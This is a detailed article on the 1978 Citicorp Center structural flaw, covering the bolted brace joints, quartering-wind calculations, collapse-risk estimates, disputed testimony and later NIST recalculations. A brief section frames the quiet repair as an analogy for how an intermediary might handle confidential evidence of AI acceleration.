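# The 1978 Citicorp Center repair: fixing a hidden danger quietly instead of warning the public, and what it implies for confidential evidence of AI acceleration

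## The tower, the people and the sequence of events

Citicorp Center, now 601 Lexington Avenue, is a 59-storey office tower in midtown Manhattan that the bank Citicorp opened in October 1977. In July 1978 its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, concluded that a strong wind hitting a corner diagonally could bring it down. Welders working at night had strengthened more than 200 joints by October. Meanwhile, the bank, the engineers and the city secretly prepared an evacuation plan and told the public that there was no danger. *The New Yorker* published the full story in May 1995. Teachers of engineering ethics have used the case ever since, mostly as a model of how to admit a mistake. Critics have objected to the secrecy, and engineers who recalculated the wind loads have questioned whether the tower needed the repair at all.

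### The tower

The building's odd shape goes back to St Peter's Lutheran Church, which had stood on one corner of the block since 1905. The bank wanted the whole block. According to the city Landmarks Preservation Commission's *Citicorp Center (now 601 Lexington Avenue) including Saint Peter’s Church* (2016), the congregation voted in May 1971 to sell, on terms that gave it a new church on the same corner. The bank also promised to leave at least 63 per cent of the new church's perimeter with nothing overhead.

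A column at that corner of the tower would have run into the church, so the designers raised the tower on four columns and placed one under the middle of each side. Each column is 24 feet square and more than 100 feet tall. The tower's corners extend 72 feet beyond the columns, over the church on one side and an open plaza on another.

LeMessurier used chevron braces to bring the weight of those overhanging corners back to the middle of each face. These large V-shaped steel diagonals sit behind the wall and carry both wind and gravity loads to the columns. According to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), he first sketched the system on a napkin in a Greek restaurant in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It had 48 braces in six tiers of eight. LeMessurier wanted the braces to be visible, but the architect put them behind the aluminium and glass, so welders could reach their joints from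 inside the offices in 1978. Steelworkers had assembled each brace on site from several sections, and the joints between those sections were the weak points.

The steel skeleton weighs 25,000 tons, about 40 per cent of the Empire State Building's. A light tower sways more, so LeMessurier had a tuned mass damper installed near the top, a concrete block of about 400 tons that floats on a film of oil and moves against the building's motion. The Landmarks Preservation Commission says it cuts sway by as much as half. The damper needs electric power, and its purpose was the tenants' comfort, not their safety.

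Citicorp occupied 26 floors of the tower and leased the rest to tenants including law and accounting firms, IBM and the Japanese consulate. A busy subway station adjoins the plaza, and in 1980 the bank estimated that 25,000 people passed through the complex each day.

### The people

- William LeMessurier (1926–2007), the structural engineer, ran a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught at Harvard. For this job he set up a New York office in a joint venture with a local firm, the Office of James Ruderman.
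- Hugh Stubbins (1912–2006), the architect, had worked with LeMessurier since his first high-rise, the State Street Bank Building in Boston, as the AIA Trust's *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (2016) recounts.
- Alan Davenport, a leading authority on tall buildings in high winds, directed the wind-tunnel laboratory at the University of Western Ontario and had tested models of the tower during its design.
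- Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer of the World Trade Center, joined as an adviser to the insurers' lawyers and became the second engineer on the repair.
- Walter Wriston was Citicorp's chairman.
- John Reed, an executive vice-president of Citicorp with an engineering background, was the first person at the bank to hear of the problem.
- Diane Hartley was an engineering student in her final year at Princeton University.
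- Lee DeCarolis was a first-year architecture student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

### Timeline

Morgenstern is the source for nearly all the dates in the summer of 1978, and the Landmarks Preservation Commission for those of the construction.

- 1 August 1974: LeMessurier's New York office accepts a proposal from the steel contractor, Bethlehem Steel, to bolt the joints of the chevron braces instead of welding them.
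- April 1975: Construction begins.
- October 1976: The steel frame reaches its full height.
- 12 October 1977: Citicorp dedicates the tower.
- First half of 1978: Hartley questions LeMessurier's New York office about diagonal winds.
- Spring 1978: DeCarolis, by his own account, telephones LeMessurier about the columns.
- May 1978: LeMessurier, by his own account, learns of the bolts while planning two towers in Pittsburgh.
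- June 1978: After a student's call, as he tells it, LeMessurier recalculates the braces for diagonal winds.
- 24 July: He flies to New York and finds that his team designed the bolts only for winds striking a face head-on.
- 26 July: He takes his figures to Davenport in Ontario.
- 28 July: He goes to his summer house in Maine to work through the wind-tunnel data and estimates the chance of collapse.
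- 31 July: He tells Stubbins's lawyer, then telephones his own liability insurer.
- 1 August: He meets the insurer's lawyers, who call in Robertson, and tells Stubbins that evening.
- 2 August: LeMessurier and Stubbins tell Reed, and Wriston comes to see them the same day.
- 3 August: The bank's representatives tentatively approve a plan to weld steel plates over the joints.
- 4 August: Robertson tells the bank to plan for an evacuation.
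- 7 August: Two bank vice-presidents and Robertson meet the Red Cross.
- 8 August: Citibank issues a press release, and LeMessurier briefs ten senior city officials.
- 9 August: A strike closes the city's major newspapers, and welding starts at about the same time.
- 1 September: Hurricane Ella heads towards New York, then turns out to sea.
- 13 September: The weather watch ends, and Citicorp gives notice that it will seek its costs from LeMessurier and Stubbins.
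- October 1978: The welders finish.
- 29 May 1995: *The New Yorker* publishes Morgenstern's article.

### How the story is known

Most of what anyone knows about that summer comes from LeMessurier. Morgenstern interviewed him and others who took part, and used a confidential thirty-page document that LeMessurier had written about the mistakes. LeMessurier called it "Project SERENE", for "Special Engineering Review of Events Nobody Envisioned".

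Morgenstern's article is best supported where someone besides LeMessurier was present. Robertson describes the first meeting with the lawyers, Arthur Nusbaum of the construction company describes the meeting with the city, and Mike Reilly of the Red Cross describes the evacuation talks. For the student's call, the days in Maine and the decision to speak up, the article relies on LeMessurier alone. It does not quote Davenport, who could have confirmed or corrected the account of the wind-tunnel data, and it gives Wriston's words only as LeMessurier remembered them. Witnesses to the same event can also disagree. LeMessurier remembered Robertson predicting that the whole building would be evacuated within hours of the bank learning the news, while Robertson recalled saying nothing of the kind.

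The SERENE document is useful as a written record, but LeMessurier had a good deal at stake when he wrote it. In it he argued that neither the literature nor the classroom generally dealt with winds that hit ordinary rectangular buildings at anything other than a right angle. He was ready to argue much the same thing if Citicorp sued him for negligence, according to the ethicist Caroline Whitbeck in *William LeMessurier*, an Online Ethics Center teaching case she wrote with Eric Plosky. The point may still be true, but the document is partly a defence.

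Later retellings rely on Morgenstern, so they add less confirmation than the same number of independent accounts would. The teaching case follows his account closely, but it says Davenport reran the wind-tunnel tests, whereas Morgenstern says Davenport retrieved and refined the old data. The Landmarks Preservation Commission is the best authority on the building itself, but it also relies on Morgenstern for the crisis, and it wrongly describes Hartley as a graduate student.

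The first serious challenge to LeMessurier's account came from Eugene Kremer, an architecture professor at Kansas State University. His *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case* (2002) collected testimony that contradicts LeMessurier on the bolts. LeMessurier said he knew nothing of the change until May 1978. Robert McNamara, who managed the Citicorp job in LeMessurier's Cambridge office, said he had put the proposal to LeMessurier and discussed its technical implications with him. He also said LeMessurier had calculated how the bolts would affect the tower's movement. If McNamara was right, LeMessurier had known about the bolts for nearly four years. Neither man was a neutral witness, because McNamara had a part in the decision he described and LeMessurier's version clears LeMessurier.

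Michael Greenburg, an attorney and popular historian, reexamined the case in a 2025 book, *The Great Miscalculation*. He found the SERENE file among LeMessurier's papers at Harvard, and Morgenstern gave him the interview notes for the 1995 article. A review in the construction trade press, ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, reports that Greenburg also quotes a member of the New York partner firm who held LeMessurier's firm responsible for the switch to bolts. The partner firm shared LeMessurier's insurer and had its own reasons to say so. The book is the fullest account so far, but it isn't independent, because its two main documents are LeMessurier's file and Morgenstern's notes. Its new interviews took place decades after the events, and LeMessurier died in 2007.

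There is little dispute about the outline of events. LeMessurier raised the alarm, the bank took notice within days, and welders made the repairs. It is uncertain who knew what before July 1978 and what prompted LeMessurier's calculations.

### The two students

LeMessurier told Morgenstern that the events began in June 1978, when a young man studying engineering in New Jersey called him. LeMessurier never named the student, whose professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. He called the student back and explained that the columns stood where they could best resist quartering winds, which strike a square building at a corner and press on two faces at once. He thought the subject would suit his own class at Harvard, so he worked out how the braces would perform in such winds, and the result surprised him.

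For years the most likely candidate was Hartley, who was writing her thesis on the tower under the Princeton engineer David Billington. Whitbeck tells her side in an addendum to the teaching case. LeMessurier's firm put Hartley in touch with Joel Weinstein, a junior engineer in the New York office, who sent her plans and many of his calculations. She thought it odd that no second engineer had initialled them. She calculated that quartering winds stressed the structure more than face winds, which strike one side at a right angle. *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse* (Holland, 2025) gives the difference as 42 per cent. She asked Weinstein for the firm's figures on quartering winds. He said he would send them, but they never came. When she told him her result, he assured her that the building was safe and its design "more efficient". She deferred to him and quoted his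 answer in the thesis beside the calculation it contradicted. Billington queried the inconsistency in his comments. Hartley doesn't claim to have pressed the matter further.

She never spoke to LeMessurier, however, and the caller was reportedly a young man. A better match came forward in 2022. DeCarolis (2022), in *Citicorp Building*, says he had chosen the tower for a class paper and that his professor, John Zoldos, disliked the position of the columns. He rang Stubbins's office, which referred him to LeMessurier. LeMessurier talked to him for a few minutes, left for a meeting and rang back about half an hour later to talk for another 15 minutes. They discussed the columns and the damper. DeCarolis says he knew nothing about quartering winds or the bolts, and never told LeMessurier anything was wrong.

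DeCarolis's account agrees with Morgenstern's on the meeting, the call back and the professor's complaint. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because those details had been in print since 1995 and DeCarolis recognised himself in 2011 while reading a popular book about the case. In his favour, he claims only to have asked a naive question, not to have helped find the flaw. His account also differs from Morgenstern's in small ways, since he was studying architecture and places the episode in the spring.

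One reported remark conflicts with LeMessurier's account. According to Whitbeck, a coworker once asked him whether the student might have been a woman, and he replied that he didn't know because he had not actually spoken with the student. Whitbeck got this from Hartley, who was not there. In a lecture at MIT in November 1995, LeMessurier had described speaking with the student. The lecture is surely better evidence of what he used to say, though not necessarily of what happened.

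Nobody has established whether Weinstein passed Hartley's worry up to LeMessurier. It is also unclear whether the New York office had ever calculated the quartering-wind stresses; Whitbeck says that she cannot know. Greenburg credits both students with some influence, and Holland thinks the truth may never come out. If Hartley's account is accurate, an outsider raised the right question with the firm before LeMessurier began to look into the problem, and a junior engineer talked her out of her concern.

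### AI acceleration evidence

AI acceleration evidence is data on how much AI systems are speeding up AI research and development. Developers keep most of it private. An intermediary is an independent body that receives this data from developers in confidence and assesses it. If the data indicates a danger, the intermediary could attempt a quiet repair, which means removing the danger with the help of those who can fix it and without telling the people exposed to it. Or it could give a public warning, which means telling those people in time for them to act. In the summer of 1978, LeMessurier, the bank and the city chose the quiet repair, and the building still stands. How far can their choice guide an intermediary facing a similar decision?

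## How a diagonal wind was thought to overload the joints

The danger LeMessurier reported in 1978 was in the joints of the chevron braces; the steel between the joints was strong enough. He calculated that a diagonal wind would pull on some of the braces 40 per cent harder than a wind blowing straight at one face, and that this would put 160 per cent more force on the bolts holding their sections together. Those bolts had replaced welds, and his team had worked out how many to use without the safety margin that the rules for columns required.

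### How the braces carry load

Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explain in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) that the braces carry half of the tower's weight and all of the wind's overturning force. The braces transfer both loads to the mast columns, which stand on the four legs and run up the middle of each face. A central core carries the rest of the weight.

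Each tier is eight floors high, and each face of a tier has one V, whose two arms run from the top corners down to the mast column. The four faces therefore have eight diagonals, which are the eight chevrons per tier that LeMessurier described. According to Kremer, the original design had five welded joints in each diagonal. That makes 240 across the tower's six tiers, which fits the "more than 200" joints that the welders strengthened.

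The designers interrupted the corner columns at every eighth floor so that they could calculate each tier by hand, as Dat Duthinh, one of the NIST engineers, explained in a 2019 article for Engineers Ireland. Because of these breaks, a corner column can't carry wind load down the building. Any force that reaches a corner has to pass into the two diagonals that meet there, one on each adjoining face.

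Gravity compresses all eight diagonals because they carry the weight of the overhanging corners. Wind adds to this compression in some diagonals and counteracts it in others. A wind from the north tips the tower southwards, stretching the four diagonals at the two northern corners and compressing the four at the southern corners. A wind from the west stretches the diagonals at the western corners and compresses those at the eastern corners.

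A northwest wind pushes on the north and west faces at once. The two effects add up at the northwest corner, so the diagonals there stretch more. At the southeast corner they add up to extra compression, which only presses the joints together. At the other two corners, the stretch from one direction cancels the compression from the other. The AIA Trust reports that LeMessurier called this "very peculiar behavior" in his 1995 MIT lecture. The wind force nearly vanished in four of the eight diagonals and nearly doubled in the other four.

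Doubling is an increase of 100 per cent, but LeMessurier usually gave a figure of 40 per cent. Geometry probably explains the difference. If a wind turns from north to northwest and its total force stays the same, it pushes south and east with about 71 per cent of that force each. The diagonals at the northwest corner take both pushes, about 141 per cent in total, which is roughly 40 per cent more than in a face wind. The force doubles only if the northwest wind pushes on each face as hard as a face wind would. Hartley's figure of 42 per cent is so close to 40 that she may well have reasoned the same way.

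Both figures come from treating the wind as a steady push. The wind-tunnel laboratory had recorded how the forces on the tower varied, but computers in the 1970s couldn't calculate the force in every brace from moment to moment, so engineers had to combine the loads on two faces by judgement. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh argues that LeMessurier appears to have added two face winds together as if they were steady and always rose and fell together, although they don't. This is his explanation for a result that he and his NIST colleagues had disputed in 2019, after analysing wind-tunnel data from a model of similar proportions.

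In 1978, however, Davenport told LeMessurier that 40 per cent was right in theory but that a real storm could make the tower vibrate and push the stress higher, according to Morgenstern. Penn State's *Citicorp Center*, a case study that draws on the MIT lecture, puts the possible increase at 60 per cent. That figure may be unreliable, because the study gets other details wrong, including which floor had the weakest joint.

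A diagonal wind is less of a worry in most towers because largely separate sets of braces or frames resist the wind in each direction. Each set has to resist only the 71 per cent of the force that acts in its direction. The AIA Trust says that a wind square to one face is the worst case for a conventional building with columns at its corners. At Citicorp, however, every diagonal brace resisted wind in both directions.

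The position of the columns may also have made the building seem safer in diagonal winds than it was. When a wind strikes one face, the columns on that side and the opposite side resist nearly all of the overturning force. A quartering wind spreads that force over all four columns. LeMessurier was therefore right to tell the student that the columns were well placed for quartering winds, but the problem was in the braces above them.

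### How 40 per cent became 160 per cent

Wind stretches a brace and gravity squeezes it. A joint in the brace has to hold only what is left after the squeeze has offset some of the stretch:

Force on the joint = wind tension − gravity compression

Suppose a face wind puts 100 units of tension into a brace and the building's weight puts in 75 units of compression. The joint has to hold the difference, 25 units. A quartering wind raises the tension by 40 per cent, to 140, but the compression stays at 75 because the building's weight hasn't changed. The joint now has to hold 65 units, an increase of 160 per cent.

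The diagonal wind adds the same 40 units of tension to the brace and the joint. That is a 40 per cent increase on the brace's original 100 units, but a 160 per cent increase on the joint's original 25. The percentage increase is four times as large for the joint because gravity offsets three-quarters of the original wind tension. If gravity had offset half of it, the force on the joint would have risen by only 80 per cent.

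By the same arithmetic, a small error about the wind could lead to a large error about how strong the bolts needed to be. If the tension rose by 60 per cent instead of 40, the joint in this example would have to hold 85 units, more than three times the original 25.

### Bolts in place of welds

LeMessurier's drawings called for full-penetration welds, in which the weld metal fills the whole thickness of the joint. A joint with a good weld of this kind can carry whatever the brace can carry, so underestimating the force on it doesn't matter much. The braces had strength to spare, and LeMessurier wasn't worried that the extra force from a quartering wind would overload them.

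A bolted joint is only as strong as its bolts, and engineers choose the number of bolts to match the force they expect. At Citicorp, they expected only the small difference between tension from wind and compression from gravity. The change to bolts therefore made the strength of the joints depend entirely on a calculation that hadn't affected it before.

The switch from welds to bolts was an ordinary cost saving. Welding on site takes skilled labour and costs more, and Bethlehem Steel thought the welds were stronger than the job needed, so it offered Citicorp a $250,000 credit to use bolts. Morgenstern puts the cost of the building at $175 million, so the saving was about 0.14 per cent.

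Bethlehem designed the bolted joints using figures for the forces that LeMessurier's firm supplied. The firm's engineers then reviewed and approved Bethlehem's shop drawings, the detailed drawings that a steel fabricator works from. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, LeMessurier praised the bolts as beautifully designed "for the forces that my people gave them". Kremer also considers the joints entirely adequate for those forces. If LeMessurier's later calculations were right, the error was in the figures that Bethlehem received.

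### Trusses in place of columns

When LeMessurier went through the New York office's work in July 1978, he found a second reason why the bolts were too few. Under an American Institute of Steel Construction specification, an engineer designing a column's joints could subtract only three-quarters of the building's dead load, meaning its own permanent weight, from the wind tension. The rule left a margin for the sensitivity shown in the worked example.

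His team had classified the braces as trusses, which are frameworks of straight members, usually arranged in triangles. The margin didn't apply to trusses, so the team could subtract the full dead load. According to Penn State, the reasoning was that a diagonal brace looks more like part of a truss than like a column. These diagonals did have that shape, but they also acted as columns, carrying half the tower's weight. LeMessurier called the classification a "subtle conceptual error".

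Penn State gives an example, repeated by the AIA Trust, in which each bolt is rated at 100 kips (one kip is 1,000 pounds of force). The table below shows the example's two face-wind cases, then applies LeMessurier's 40 per cent increase to the same figures.

| Wind and rule | Wind tension | Dead load subtracted | Force on the joint | Bolts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face wind, truss rule | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 4 |
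| Face wind, column rule | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 8 |
| Quartering wind, truss rule | 2,800 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Quartering wind, column rule | 2,800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 16 |

The figures are probably simplified for teaching. In this example, gravity offsets four-fifths of the wind tension, so under the truss rule the quartering wind triples the force on the joint, a rise of 200 per cent instead of 160. The example still shows how the two decisions combined. The joint had four bolts, but allowing for quartering winds under the column rule would have required 16.

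The truss classification doesn't explain everything. Under the column rule, the joint would have had eight bolts with a combined rating of 800 kips, but the force in the quartering wind would have been 1,200 kips, even with the building's full weight offsetting part of the wind's pull. Eight bolts would still have been much safer than four, especially since engineers normally rate bolts well below the load that breaks them.

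### Why neither discovery was alarming by itself

By his own account, LeMessurier heard about the bolts in May 1978 and wasn't worried. Bolted joints were a sound and normal choice for the forces everyone had in mind. The quartering-wind effect would also have given him little reason to worry if the joints had been welded. Morgenstern writes that the braces would ordinarily have absorbed the extra load easily.

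LeMessurier became concerned in June because he knew both that quartering winds put extra tension on the braces and that bolts held the braces together. He went to New York to find out whether his team had allowed for those winds when it approved the bolts. It hadn't, so nobody had sized the bolts for the extra tension. He learned about the truss rule only after that.

Most short accounts mention two causes. *Citicorp Center Lessons* (2026), an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers, attributes the danger to 40 per cent more stress and weaker joints. 99% Invisible traces the danger back to the church that forced the columns away from the corners, and describes a series of small problems that were each harmless alone. Both leave out the truss classification. Leaving it out makes the failure look more like bad luck than it was, because the column rule existed to protect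 joints if engineers underestimated the wind.

### What the building code required

New York's rules on wind had changed shortly before the design began. Kremer found that until late 1968 the city required engineers to design every structural frame for "horizontal wind pressure from any direction". The new code dropped that wording, and in the early 1970s it referred only to winds at right angles to a building's faces. It also included a table of wind pressures for different heights, although the Citicorp designers went further and commissioned wind-tunnel tests.

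Engineers disagree about what the new wording meant. Matthys Levy, a structural engineer whom Kremer consulted, thought the code still implied that a designer should consider wind from every direction. Park and colleagues at NIST conclude that an engineer could reasonably read it as requiring only winds perpendicular to the faces of a square building. The NIST reading fits the text better, since the city had removed the words that would have settled the question, so LeMessurier probably complied with the code.

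Complying with the code doesn't show that LeMessurier did enough, because a code sets a minimum. Kremer argues that an engineer who departs so far from normal practice has to go beyond routine checks. Penn State quotes LeMessurier as telling his MIT audience that "Nobody and his brother would ever look at the diagonal winds", but the earlier wording of New York's code weakens that defence. Until a few years before he designed the tower, it required engineers to design for wind from any direction. Kremer also says that the designers of many other tall buildings took quartering winds into account.

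In his article for Engineers Ireland, Duthinh adds that LeMessurier did not try at the time to get the code changed. If his calculations were right, the code could have allowed someone else to repeat the mistake.

### Who knew

LeMessurier said he neither knew of the bolts nor studied quartering winds before 1978. McNamara and Stanley Goldstein, two senior members of his firm, contradicted parts of that account. McNamara said he had discussed the bolts with LeMessurier when Bethlehem proposed them. Goldstein was the partner in charge of the New York office, which prepared the construction drawings.

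Goldstein's role is awkward for both sides. By LeMessurier's account, Goldstein told him about the bolts by telephone during the meeting about the Pittsburgh towers, and seemed surprised that he didn't know. McNamara told Kremer that the firm's Cambridge office approved the bolts in principle, and its New York office approved the details and the strength of each joint on the shop drawings.

Even if McNamara was right, LeMessurier could still have missed the danger. The calculations McNamara remembered were about how far the bolts would stretch and let the tower move. An engineer could have done them correctly, been reassured by the results, and still not known whether the bolts could hold in a quartering wind.

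Other sources don't settle the point. Karagianis, in *The Right Stuff*, a profile for an MIT magazine, writes that LeMessurier "okayed the change" and, a paragraph later, that he learned of it a month before the student's call in June 1978. She may have meant that his firm okayed it. According to ENR, LeMessurier said he never knew who had done the calculations for the change. That is surprising, since he had gone through the New York office's work himself and written thirty pages about the mistakes.

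The two colleagues also disputed his account of the wind. McNamara told Kremer that engineers customarily considered quartering winds in tall buildings, and that LeMessurier had studied them early on and "concluded that the quartering wind did not govern the design". Goldstein said that "quartering wind is always considered", but that the bracing had seemed simple and was deceptive, and that a tower strong enough for face winds seemed obviously strong enough for quartering ones.

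Goldstein's explanation is more convincing than McNamara's because it doesn't protect Goldstein, whose office shared the assumption and approved the joints. McNamara's version puts the judgement on LeMessurier. The statements Kremer quotes from both men date from 1995 or later, so they were recalling decisions made more than twenty years before. But they agree that the firm had thought about quartering winds, and LeMessurier had a strong interest in saying that nobody had.

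The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. LeMessurier may have looked briefly at quartering winds in the early 1970s and decided that they didn't matter. The design had welded joints then, so even a mistaken answer would have done no harm. When Bethlehem later proposed bolts, someone needed to check the winds again. LeMessurier might have remembered the early look as no study at all, while McNamara remembered it as a decision. This is only a guess, but it fits the testimony better than the idea that one of them invented his story.

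It's also unclear who chose the truss rule. Morgenstern and the AIA Trust attribute the choice to LeMessurier's people. The Online Ethics Center blames the New York contractors, saying they interpreted the building code in a way that exempted many of the braces. LeMessurier's people more likely made the choice, because they gave Bethlehem the forces, and whoever calculated those forces had to decide how much of the dead load to subtract.

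### A danger between separate teams

Each group had a limited task and could check its own work without finding anything wrong, but nobody was assigned to check how a quartering wind would affect a bolted joint. The Cambridge office designed the braces and, according to Penn State, supplied the forces for the joints. The New York office approved the joint details and considered only face winds. Bethlehem designed bolts for the forces it received. Davenport's laboratory had data on wind from every direction, but it had tested the tower a year before anyone proposed the bolts.

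Reviewing the drawings was unlikely to catch the problem, because Bethlehem's bolts matched the forces the drawings showed. The AIA Trust recommends involving everyone from the principal to the junior engineers in a decision like the change to bolts, and adds that the people who should have reviewed the drawings arguably never saw them. ENR's reviewer thinks the divided design process may deserve as much blame as LeMessurier.

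But division between teams can't be the whole explanation. The New York office had approved the bolts, so it had both of the facts that later alarmed LeMessurier once Hartley asked about quartering winds. A junior engineer answered her question and reassured her, whereas LeMessurier had the authority to reopen the design and was curious enough to do the calculation himself.

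## How likely collapse was, as estimated in 1978 and recalculated since

LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would hit New York once every 16 years on average, or once every 55 years if the tuned mass damper was working. Four decades later, engineers at NIST found that winds striking a tower of this shape at its corners load it less than winds striking its faces. If they are right, LeMessurier was wrong to think corner winds were the greater danger. But their work leaves open whether the bolts were strong enough for winds on the faces, so the likelihood of collapse is still unknown.

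### From wind forces to return periods

At LeMessurier's request, Davenport's laboratory reexamined the files and magnetic tapes from its tests on the tower. According to Morgenstern, the laboratory calculated the wind force in each structural member, with and without the damper running, and left LeMessurier to interpret the numbers.

In Maine, LeMessurier checked the tower joint by joint and floor by floor. The weakest joint was on the thirtieth floor, and he concluded that if it gave way, the whole tower would fall. Greenburg told Holland that the design had "no redundancy", so the rest of the frame couldn't take over the load from a broken joint.

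LeMessurier then used New York weather records from Davenport to calculate the return period of a storm severe enough to break that joint, which is the average time between such storms. It was 16 years without the damper and 55 with it. The damper made a difference because some of the force in the braces came from the tower's own vibration.

A 16-year return period meant that the tower had a 1-in-16 chance of meeting such a storm in any year, including the first. The chance of at least one such storm in *n* years is 1 − (15/16)ⁿ, or about 76 per cent for the 22 years from 1978 to the end of the century. With the damper always running, it would have been about 33 per cent. LeMessurier later wrote that there had been "a 100% probability of total collapse by the end of the century", but his own return periods give lower figures. He may have assumed that a 16-year storm was bound to come within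 22 years.

The yearly risk lay somewhere between 1 in 55 and 1 in 16, depending on how reliable the damper was. The most severe storms would have broken the joint even with the damper running. Less severe ones would have broken it only if the damper had stopped. If *q* is the chance that the damper fails in one of these lesser storms, then:

Yearly chance of collapse = 1/55 + *q* × (1/16 − 1/55)

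If the damper failed in half of those storms, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 25. LeMessurier believed that emergency generators could keep the damper running. Robertson refused to count the damper as a safety device, which amounts to assuming it would always fail (*q* = 1). After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, he remarked that the twin towers' emergency generators had lasted 15 minutes.

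Some recent accounts give the longer return period as 50 years rather than 55, including Holland's article and *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025), a review from the American Society of Civil Engineers. The difference hardly matters, because the weather statistics weren't good enough to distinguish the two. Park and colleagues point out that even modestly reliable statistics on hurricane wind speeds and directions didn't exist when engineers designed the tower. LeMessurier made his estimate only a few years later. The safest reading of his figures is that he expected a storm capable of bringing down the tower within decades, when an office tower should stand for centuries.

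### Why LeMessurier wouldn't name a wind speed

On 1 August the insurers' lawyers asked LeMessurier how strong a wind would blow the building down. They suggested 80, 90 or 95 miles per hour. He would say only that it would take the kind of storm that might occur once in 16 years.

He told them that wind speed alone meant little, because every structure is sensitive to particular winds. An 85-mile-per-hour wind blowing for 16 minutes from the northwest might threaten a given building less than an 80-mile-per-hour wind blowing for 14 minutes from the southwest. Direction determines which braces stretch and how the tower vibrates. Duration matters because gusts and vibration have more chances to combine in one high peak when the wind blows longer. A return period can account for all of these factors because it measures how often storms that would break the joint occur, whatever their speed.

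LeMessurier meant that each year there was a one-in-16 chance of a storm that he expected would break the joint. Two later accounts misread this as the chance that the tower would fail once such a storm came. Marani (2025), in *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis*, adds a wind speed, writing that the tower had a one-in-16 chance of failing if diagonal winds exceeded 70 miles per hour and the damper lost power. ENR also describes a one-in-16 chance of failure in powerful diagonal winds. On Marani's reading, the tower would survive 15 out of 16 such storms, which is a much smaller danger.

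### The risk during the repair

On 1 September LeMessurier told the bank that the half-repaired tower could withstand a 200-year storm with its damper running. By the time the welders finished in October, it could withstand a 700-year storm without the damper.

These figures allow a rough, illustrative calculation of the risk during the repair, though there is no sign that anyone did it in 1978. It assumes that all of a year's dangerous storms arrive in August, September and October, spread evenly, so each month carries a third of the yearly risk.

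| Month | Return period used | Chance of collapse, damper running in August | Chance of collapse, damper out all August |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 55 years (16 without the damper) | 0.61% | 2.08% |
| September | 200 years | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| October | 700 years | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Total | | about 0.8% | about 2.3% |

The totals are about 1 in 120 and 1 in 44. August accounts for three-quarters of the first total and nine-tenths of the second, so a delay in starting the welding would have added far more risk than a delay in finishing it. Without any repair, the risk with the damper running would have been 1.8 per cent that season and in every season after it.

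The assumptions could make the totals too high or too low. Some dangerous winds come in winter and spring, which would lower the totals. The welders also began with the most critical joints, so by late August the tower was already stronger than assumed in the table. But the October figure is for the finished tower, and the welders were still working that month. The September figure also depends on the damper.

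Averages like these were of little use on the morning of 1 September, when Hurricane Ella was off Cape Hatteras. The risk over the next two days depended on the storm's path and could have been far higher than a yearly chance of 1 in 200 suggests.

### The NIST recalculation

In the NIST blog post *Blown Away*, engineer Duthinh explains that his team had developed a method of calculating wind loads called database-assisted design, and chose to study Citicorp because a famous building would draw attention to the method. He writes that the result surprised them.

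Older methods reduce the wind to a few steady loads. Database-assisted design uses continuous records of wind pressure from all over a model building. A computer applies those pressures to a simulated frame, adds the effects of the tower's vibration, and calculates the force in each member at every instant. The engineer then finds the highest force in each member, without guessing whether the peak loads on two faces occur at the same time.

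The original wind-tunnel tests were confidential, so Park and colleagues at NIST used public data from Tokyo Polytechnic University. The university's model was a plain square block, five times as tall as it was wide, with 500 pressure sensors taking 1,000 readings a second for 30 seconds. The team took the pressures from 400 of the sensors and applied them to a simulated tower 238 metres high, with a frame like Citicorp's. The simulated wind speed at the roof was 44.6 metres per second, about 100 miles per hour.

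Quartering winds produced lower values on every measure in the table below. The overturning moment is the wind force multiplied by its leverage, and it measures how strongly the wind pushes the tower toward tipping over.

| Peak value | Face wind | Quartering wind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturning moment along the wind (giganewton-metres) | 5.35 | 4.31 | −19% |
| Overturning moment across the wind (giganewton-metres) | 6.01 | 2.90 | −52% |
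| Force in the most heavily loaded leg (meganewtons) | 104 | 73.7 | −29% |
| Share of capacity used in the most heavily loaded chevron brace | 0.82 | 0.61 | −25% |

Forces in all four legs were 20 to 30 per cent lower in quartering winds. The moment across the wind differed most. Air flowing past a flat-faced tower sheds swirls from alternate sides, which rock the building sideways. In a face wind, this sideways moment was 12 per cent larger than the moment along the wind. It was less than half as large in a quartering wind.

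Duthinh concluded that if the designers had made the tower safe for face winds, it would also have been safe for quartering winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded. The strengthening would then have been unnecessary.

### The mistake LeMessurier may have made

In 2020, after seeing results from the original Ontario tests, Duthinh published his explanation that LeMessurier had added the winds on two faces without allowing for gusts that peak at different moments. He argues that modern analysis rules out the combinations that worried LeMessurier for any return period an engineer would normally consider. If he is right, the estimated return period of 16 years was far too short.

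The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it applies only to the fluctuating part of the wind. A steady northwest wind constantly pushes the tower both south and east, so part of the two loads does add up.

Under a modern American Society of Civil Engineers rule that Duthinh cites, engineers apply 75 per cent of the wind load to each of two faces at once. Citicorp's braces resisted wind in both directions, so under this rule they would have to carry 150 per cent of the load from one face. That 50 per cent increase is slightly larger than LeMessurier's 40 per cent. The rule is a simplification, and a full wind-tunnel analysis might give a lower figure, but an engineer using the rule today would also find that these braces needed extra strength.

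The 16-year figure also probably did not depend on adding two face winds. LeMessurier calculated the 40 per cent in June, but in July he based the return periods on forces that Davenport's laboratory had calculated for each member. In 1964 Davenport had published a method for dealing with random gusts, and Duthinh is surprised that LeMessurier went ahead with the repair after consulting Davenport. If the laboratory used that method, Duthinh's explanation applies to the June calculation but not the July estimate. The member forces from July 1978 could settle the question, but they don't appear to have been published.

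### Whether the bolts were strong enough for any wind

The simulated tower had proportions similar to the real one's, but no sloping roof and no neighbouring buildings. Park and colleagues thought the roof wouldn't change the comparison between wind directions, but they couldn't tell how the neighbouring buildings would affect it.

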